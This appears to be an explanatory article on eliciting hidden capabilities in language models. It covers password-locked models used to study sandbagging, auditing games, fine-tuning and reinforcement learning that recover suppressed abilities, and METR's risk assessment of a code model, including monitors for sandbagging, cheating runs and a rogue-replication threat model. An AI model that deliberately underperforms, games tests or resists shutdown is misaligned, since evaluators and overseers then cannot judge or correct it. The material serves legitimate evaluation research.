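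| Multiple-choice questions | Mistral 7B | 15,439 | Near the password score after a few hundred examples |

The locked model probably fell short on explaining bugs because the strong model had learned this task partly through reinforcement learning, which worked better than fine-tuning on the reference explanations alone. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the locked model on the strong model's explanations, it scored nearly as well as it did with the password.

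The quality of the examples mattered too. Locked models fine-tuned on answers from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, scored higher than Llama 7B but often far lower than they did with the password, no matter how many answers they were trained on.

### Why so few examples are enough

A locked model already has two ways of answering in its weights, so an example C++ program only has to change which one the model uses. A single program can't teach a model to solve hundreds of unrelated problems.

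Suppose that, without the password, the model gives a weight of s to answering like a good programmer and 1 − s to answering like a poor one. If it updated these weights like a perfect statistician after seeing a program y, the new weight s′ would satisfy:

s′ / (1 − s′) = s / (1 − s) × P(y | good) / P(y | poor)

Suppose s starts at 0.01% and y is a correct program of 200 tokens, each on average 5% more likely to come from the good programmer. The last ratio is then 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, so this one program raises s to about 63%.

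A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so it provides much less evidence. If the good answerer picks the right letter 65% of the time and the poor one 35%, each example multiplies the odds by only 1.9, and it takes 15 examples to bring s above 50%. Greenblatt and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their multiple-choice model needed so many more examples. They add that longer answers are harder to memorise.

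Real training is less efficient than this calculation implies. The researchers repeated small sets of examples until the model had seen between 256 and 1,024, counting repeats. Some of the recovery also didn't depend on good answers. Training on a few of the weak model's own answers raised the score on two of the four tasks, though much less than good examples did, perhaps because almost any further training disturbs the lock a little.

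The password score also shows that a locked model had the ability before any further training. In the 2021 experiments, Google's models gained about ten points from 374 training examples, but without such a score nobody could tell how much of the gain was new learning.

### Prompting a locked model

Prompts did much worse. Greenblatt and colleagues tried several on the model locked for mathematics. It stayed locked when they used one to ten solved problems, paraphrases of the password, or two simple jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's training. Only text very close to the real password unlocked it.

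They describe this as a check that the lock wasn't too fragile, not as a fair test of prompting, and they made no special effort to make it resist jailbreaks. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (sandbagging means performing below one's ability on purpose). One team prepared five models and locked two of them. A second team, which didn't know which two, had 160 person-hours to find them by prompting the models, reading their answers and examining their internal activity.

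The second team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model locked to imitate one with 8 billion. The team had tried solved examples and 16 different system prompts, including Bible verses, but many of these raised the scores of unlocked models at least as much as Cedar's. The team's final estimate was a 25% chance that Cedar was locked, and a more than 90% chance that each of the three unlocked models was.

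The other locked model, Oak, scored below its ability only on security exercises in which a model uses a command line and Python to find a hidden piece of text. One prompt raised its score on these exercises by 8 percentage points, and the password raised it by 13. Prompting may therefore have recovered more than half of the gap, but the team could not distinguish this from the ordinary gains that prompts produced in other models.

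Reading a model's failed programs can reveal a lock. In a practice round, the first team locked a model on BigCodeBench, the set of practical Python tasks, by training it on deliberately flawed code. It solved 41% of the tasks without the password and 54% with it. Some of its mistakes looked intentional, such as subtracting 1 from a variable for no reason. Cedar's mistakes looked like the smaller model's because Cedar had learned from that model's real answers.

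Testers can also write the first words of the answer themselves and let the model continue. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that this partly recovered a locked model's ability without training or examples. The jailbreak that failed in the mathematics test, by contrast, only asked the model to begin with certain words.

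### Learning from test results alone

If nobody can write good examples but software can check answers, testers can use reinforcement learning instead. One version that Greenblatt and colleagues used, called expert iteration, works like this for code:

1. The locked model writes one program for each of 640 problems, without the password.
2. Software tests the programs and keeps the best 64.
3. The researchers fine-tune the model on those 64 and start again, for 50 rounds in total.

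Reinforcement learning recovered most of the locked model's coding ability. It worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model had been trained to imitate a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that was so bad at mathematics that the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to learn from. Reinforcement learning failed when the researchers trained locked models to produce random tokens instead of a weak model's answers.

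The method depends on the model sometimes succeeding by chance. Fifty rounds of 640 programs make 32,000 attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of success, the first round alone should produce about six correct programs. If the chance is 1 in a million, all 50 rounds together have only a 3% chance of producing even one, and the model would look as if it lacked the ability.

### Harder locks, and the difference between choosing and writing

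In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues made password-locked models harder to unlock by adding circuit breaking, which trains a model's internal activity, as well as its answers, to change when the password is missing. They compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it runs. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) describe the study's method and results in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*.

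According to Le and colleagues, prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. A likely reason is that a prompt has to change only one token to correct a multiple-choice answer, while a working program needs hundreds of tokens to be right.

Le and colleagues found a related problem when they applied their own form of steering to one of the circuit-broken models. Judged by its multiple-choice answers, the model seemed to have recovered 89% of the gap. But much of what it wrote freely was incoherent, and counting only coherent answers reduced the recovery to 35%.

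In their other experiments, fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap on multiple-choice science questions for eleven ordinary locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. But on a circuit-broken model they built, none of their methods, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19%. That model still had the ability, since it did almost as well with the password as the original model had. So even a failed attempt at fine-tuning doesn't prove that an ability is missing.

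### Recovered or newly taught

Fine-tuning can also cause the opposite mistake by giving a model an ability it didn't have. In the second phase of their game, Taylor and colleagues let the searching team train the models. For each task, the team fine-tuned a model many times on one correct answer from a stronger model and kept the version that scored highest. After this training, Cedar beat its password score on each task they tried, and the team became 96% confident that Cedar was locked.

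The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's security exercises. When the researchers did so after the game, one example raised Oak's score by about 35 points, or about 270% of the 13-point gap between its scores with and without the password. Either the example taught Oak something new or the password had never brought out everything Oak could do. The password score is therefore a reliable minimum for a model's ability, but not a maximum.

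Unlocked models improved too. One gained 10 points on hard science questions after seeing a single example, and the small Llama reference model gained 10 points on reasoning problems. Most models reached nearly 100% at noughts and crosses because the opponent always played the same way, so the models could copy the winning moves from the example. Choosing the best-scoring version of each model would also have inflated the gains somewhat.

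A large gain alone therefore doesn't show that a model had a hidden ability. Testers also need to measure how much the same training helps a similar model with no hidden ability, and to check that the example doesn't contain the test answers.

### Locks and natural failures

The main objection to these experiments is that they used models trained to hide an ability, while nobody trained GPT-5.4 to be bad at Brainfuck or Codex to copy bugs. Natural failures like these may have a different cause, so a method that recovers a deliberately hidden ability may not fix them. Greenblatt and colleagues used locked models because researchers knew of few natural cases in 2024. In one, researchers found that some models gave worse answers to users who described themselves as uneducated.

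They accept much of the objection. A lock can be a simple rule about one phrase, while a natural failure may depend on the context in complicated ways. The locked models had also trained on good answers to the locked task, so those answers were probably easier to bring back than an ability a model had never used in that form. In a post about the paper, two of its authors, Roger and Greenblatt, call locked models a useful check for cases where nobody is hiding anything, but "not an amazing model" of those cases.

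Some of their results partly answer the objection. In one version, the lock was the language and notation of the problem instead of a phrase. The model was good at mathematics problems in English but imitated the weak model when the problems were in Spanish with a different notation, and a few examples unlocked it just as easily. Because locks added later might be only a thin layer over the original ability, they also trained very small models with the lock in place from the start. These models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but the total was still small.

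A later paper, *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), suggests that ordinary locks are too easy to undo. It argues that if a method succeeds on a model whose hidden ability is easy to bring out, that is little evidence that the method would work on a more capable model.

Experiments on locked models probably understate how well prompting works on ordinary models, because locked models learn to ignore prompts that lack the password and ordinary models haven't been trained to ignore helpful prompts. For example, two solved examples and access to Python more than tripled DeepSeek V3's score on Countdown. The experiments therefore show that a model can have a large ability that many prompts fail to reveal, but they can't show how often this happens in ordinary models.

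### After prompting alone has failed

Prompting a model shows only the minimum it can do. Trying more prompts of the same kind adds little if models with and without the hidden ability would both fail. Fine-tuning on a few correct answers is a better test because it depends much less on finding the right wording. Taylor and colleagues recommend it even when testers can't tell whether a model is hiding anything, since it can also bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss.

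The answers used for training should come from the task being tested. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, training on examples from one subject often unlocked a model's ability in others, and a model locked on both code and mathematics improved at both after training on only one. But training Oak on reasoning or coding problems did not improve its performance on security exercises, the only task on which its ability was hidden.

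Good answers are hardest to get for the most difficult tasks. If no person or other model can solve a problem, nobody can provide a demonstration, and reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds and the tester can recognise when it has. Open-ended research may meet neither condition. Taylor and colleagues also warn that training a reasoning model on another model's answers could disrupt its own way of reasoning, so its score might fall for reasons unrelated to ability.

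Greenblatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning also doesn't show what a model could do with better tools or a better scaffold. GPT-5.4 needed a command line to write its Brainfuck generator, and GPT-5.6 Sol needed its earlier reasoning to keep track of a game. Either model could still have scored low if it had been trained on a few good answers but left in its original setup.

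## Judging the risk of a code model from the score it was brought to

Safety evaluators who want to show that a model is too weak to cause a certain kind of harm have to argue from its failures. They need reasons to think that the model failed because it lacked the ability, and that nobody is likely to get it to perform much better. METR made this kind of argument in November 2025 about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model. It concluded that two kinds of risk from the model were low, and that they would probably stay low for OpenAI's models over the following six months unless progress sped up sharply.

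### Two threats and one estimate

METR considered two developments that it sees as steps towards AI systems taking control from people. In the first, AI makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or causes a rapid rise in AI abilities in some other way. In the second, called rogue replication, an AI system acquires the money and computers it needs to run without people, and keeps them when people try to shut it down. METR did not consider misuse by people or assess whether the model's aims matched its developer's.

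The model's 50% time horizon came out at 2 hours 42 minutes. The 95% confidence interval ran from 75 to 350 minutes. METR then looked for ways in which this estimate could be too low:

| Treatment of the results | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 2 h 42 min |
| Leaving out seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Counting successful cheating as success | about 3 h 50 min |
| Both changes | about 5 h 15 min |

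METR found the faulty tasks by reading failed runs from an earlier version of the model. Some tasks had ambiguous instructions, and others assumed tools that the agent didn't have. Because METR looked for faults only among failures, the check could only raise the estimate. The effect of cheating came from very few runs. An automatic monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and staff confirmed cheating in 14 of them.

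METR gave each attempt a budget of 32 million tokens, the largest it had used, although tokens beyond the first 5 million helped only modestly. METR also tried OpenAI's own Codex tool, which gave a time horizon of less than an hour on a slightly different set of tasks. A tester who had used only Codex would have estimated a time horizon well under half of METR's estimate.

The model might also have underperformed on purpose. METR checked 81 transcripts that included the model's private reasoning and found no sign of this. But the monitor that screened many of them had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test, so it could have missed some real ones. METR calls its evidence on this point weak.

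METR had little time for any of this. On November 12, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the model and that METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

### From a time horizon to a low risk

To turn the estimate into a forecast, METR simulated many repeats of its measurements. Each repeat gave a time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a growth rate for OpenAI's models. METR projected each repeat forward, treating the model as 60 days older than it was because OpenAI might have had something similar in private. To get a deliberately high figure, it then took the 97.5th percentile of the projections for April 2026, which was 13 hours 25 minutes. Other reasonable methods might have given a higher figure, so METR set its upper bound at 20 hours.

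A model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail at least half the time on longer tasks, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it. METR argued that this was too unreliable for a tenfold speed-up of research, because people would have to check the model's work. If checking takes a share f of the time that writing the code would have taken, then:

speed-up ≤ 1 / f

METR thinks that detailed checking takes more than a tenth of the writing time in at least some areas, so the speed-up there is less than tenfold. Rogue replication would require the model to work reliably while police or fraud investigators tried to stop it. METR had also seen agents do worse in messy real settings than on its tests. Models that could solve hour-long coding problems made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

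So METR based its argument that the model was safe on more than some failed tests. It used the failures to set a rough upper bound on the model's ability and the trend to project that bound forward. Experience with earlier models suggested that even a model at the bound would be too weak to pose either threat.

An elicitation gap would do its damage at the first of these steps. Suppose that better prompting or a better scaffold would multiply the time horizon by g, and that the projection would grow in proportion. It would pass METR's bound when:

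13.4 × g > 20, or g > 1.49

A gap of about 50% would therefore be enough. METR set no separate margin for elicitation, and its most generous treatment of the results nearly doubled the main estimate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the January 2026 change to its task set also raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%, without any change to GPT-5.

But the argument had a wider safety margin than this calculation suggests. The projection of 13 hours 25 minutes was already close to a worst case, and the main estimate would have to grow more than sevenfold to reach 20 hours. METR also considered that a model that reached 20 hours would still be too weak to pose either threat.

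An understated score also matters less if METR's tests understate every model by a similar factor. METR judged what a two-hour horizon means in practice partly by watching models that thousands of programmers had already tried to get the most out of, so its judgment already accounts for much of an error that all the models share. A model that METR's scaffold suited unusually badly would be a bigger problem, because its low score would look like an ordinary point on the trend.

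### What METR had to take on trust

METR could not try every scaffold, so it asked OpenAI for written assurances. OpenAI replied that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. It added that it had not directly trained the model to hide its reasoning, and that METR's results matched what OpenAI expected from the amount of training compute. METR did not verify these answers and assumed for its assessment that they were true.

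METR had introduced this checklist with GPT-5. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading.

The assurance about techniques can close the gap when the developer knows of a technique that the evaluator didn't use. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its earlier reasoning, OpenAI was already using retained reasoning and compaction in its own products, and asking OpenAI directly might have revealed this. But even an honest developer can't disclose a technique it hasn't found.

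Under their agreement, OpenAI could also have blocked METR from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not lead it to change any conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### What elicitation guidelines ask of evaluators

METR (2024), in elicitation guidelines published before any of these tests, set the target as what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement. Measuring the model as it stands isn't enough, because somebody may steal and fine-tune it, or many users may try prompts that no tester thought of.

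The guidelines ask evaluators to start with at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, and to give the model the best scaffold available. They then study its failures on a set of practice tasks. What they should do about a failure depends on how easily someone could fix it:

- A spurious failure has little to do with ability and has a simple fix that works on nearly all tasks. The scaffold may have cut off the instructions, or the model may have refused, or stopped early with most of its tokens unspent. Evaluators should fix all of these, even in the final test, or count the run as a success.
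- A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. Evaluators should try to fix it on the practice tasks, but let it count if it returns in the final test.
- A trade-off has a fix that helps on some tasks and may hurt on others. A model might check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Evaluators can fix it in the final test, or work on it beforehand and let any remaining failures count.

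Different kinds of failure can look the same in a transcript. METR lists difficulty using information from earlier in a task as a real failure, but treats information lost when the scaffold shortens the history as a trade-off. A model that keeps returning to an idea it has already rejected may be reasoning badly, or its scaffold may have deleted the rejection from the history. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not tested whether failures fall into these groups.

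Evaluators should also read every final run that fell short of the best score and write down why. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically, and that their safety margin covers what more elicitation, computation or time might add. METR notes that another team trying 100 strategies might find one that produces a large gain within a week, and evaluators don't have to rule that out. METR would like a second team to try to beat the score, and suggests running the procedure on a password-locked model to see whether it recovers the hidden ability.

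The UK AI Security Institute estimates that elicitation can improve performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would, which is one guide to the size of the margin.

In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR followed its own guidelines well on tokens and on examining failures, but it describes no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning would have been the strongest addition because it works well on models with hidden abilities, though it has limits on frontier models. Redwood Research points out that a model may perform best with strategies no human would use, so training it to imitate human solutions could fail to bring out its full ability.

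### When the tests run out of room

By 2026, METR could no longer rely on the time horizon in the same way. Since May, its results page has carried a notice that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that small modelling decisions affect the estimates more now that models fail so few of the tasks.

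By June, the treatment of cheating had a much larger effect on the estimate. It changed the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of more than 20, compared with about 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. When METR excluded the runs with cheating, it got 71 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, rather than on its own measurement of the model.

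METR built harder tasks in response. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original set, and puts the doubling time in METR's original chart at four months. At that rate, time horizons would almost triple in six months, the period METR's 2025 conclusion was meant to cover, so a margin for later progress is soon used up.

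The new evaluation includes designing AI evaluations and grading philosophical arguments, which software can't easily score. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models graded arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the result.

These low scores are harder to interpret than a failed unit test. The models may lack the skill, or testers may not yet know how to bring it out. The usual remedies, choosing among many samples and fine-tuning on good answers, are hard to apply to research judgement.

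Evaluators can get around some of this by measuring the feared outcome directly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was already speeding up research inside the company. A direct measurement doesn't depend on whether an outside tester found the right prompt, because Anthropic's own staff have a strong incentive to get the most from their models. But outsiders can't check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

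### When another model answers

A model can also get a low score because another model answered some of the questions. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that detect queries on some sensitive topics, such as cybersecurity, and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it set the safeguards cautiously and that they sometimes catch harmless requests, but that they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

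A safety classifier can divert a much larger share of requests on a particular test than its average over all users suggests. After Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1 with an additional safety classifier, the model's score on one debugging test fell from 86.2 to 25.9. *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (Saxton, 2026) explains that only three of the 12 tasks had reached Fable 5. The classifier reacted to words such as "vulnerability" and even "fix", and the benchmark gave zero for every task sent to another model. If all 12 tasks counted equally, even a perfect model could have scored only 25. The reported 25.9 suggests slightly different weights, but it is so close to that ceiling that it reveals almost nothing about how well Fable 5 debugs code.

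If the safeguards redirect a share r of the tasks, the score depends on what the testers do with the redirected answers:

score with redirected answers counted = (1 − r) × main model's score + r × substitute's score

score with redirected answers as zero = (1 − r) × main model's score

When some tasks are redirected to a substitute model, each model's score covers only the tasks it receives. If the main model scores 90%, the substitute scores 70%, and a fifth of the tasks are redirected, the overall score is 86% when the substitute's answers count and 72% when redirected tasks count as failures. The 86% describes what a customer gets. Neither figure measures what the main model could do on the redirected tasks, which may be the ones that matter for safety.

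The best way to measure the distortion is to test the same weights with and without the safeguards. Anthropic's September release came close to this. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) reports that Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights, in one table. Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the difference to cybersecurity safeguards, even though the tasks were not about cybersecurity.

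Safeguards can also change while a model's name stays the same. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, though it still barred work in areas such as virology. Biology scores from July and September could therefore differ a great deal without any change in the model.

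METR's guidelines treat ethical refusals as spurious failures, because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them. By the same reasoning, evaluators who want to know what someone who stole a model could do with it need to test a version without safeguards. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that developers give outside evaluators access to such a version, and OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that it called "railfree". The safeguards should stay on when the aim is to measure how much harm an ordinary customer could do with the public product.

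### When the best score overstates the model

Evaluators who try hard not to understate a model's abilities can end up overstating them. METR calculated the score of a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. Its time horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes with faulty tasks excluded, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at the time. METR used the figure only to check that its tasks could measure longer horizons. It doubted that anyone could build an agent nearly that good with one attempt per task, because the calculation selects each agent's luckiest results after the fact.

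Even a fair score may count work that people would reject. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a brief news summary, reports that maintainers, the people who run a software project, rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, for reasons including poor code quality and failure to follow project conventions. METR also found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. Some of these faults may be easy to fix with feedback, so a rejected change doesn't prove that the model couldn't have written an acceptable one.

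A model also fails about half the time on tasks at its 50% time horizon. At 80% reliability, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon fell from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 30 minutes. Fitting METR's S-shaped curve to both figures gives a slope of about 0.82 and predicts a 99% horizon of just over half a minute. METR doesn't publish such estimates because it would need many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. Still, the calculation shows that a model's 50% horizon can be far longer than the tasks it completes dependably.

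Even a high score can hide this problem. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would succeed five times in a row only 86% of the time.

Test scores may overstate what models can do in everyday work by much more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. These ratios suggest that a time horizon measured on clean, self-contained problems carries over poorly to ordinary research. They don't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks, because they compare different kinds of task and the larger figures are extrapolated from other benchmarks.

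How much a model's unreliability reduces risk depends on the threat. Suppose a plan has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the whole plan about once in 1,000 tries, which would make it useless as an employee. But if failed attempts carry no penalty and nobody notices them, 1,000 independent copies have a 62% chance of at least one success. METR's argument about rogue replication is stronger than this example might suggest, because a failed attempt at replication can alert the people trying to stop the model. For harms that a model can attempt repeatedly without being noticed, evaluators should pay more attention to the best of many attempts than to the average one.
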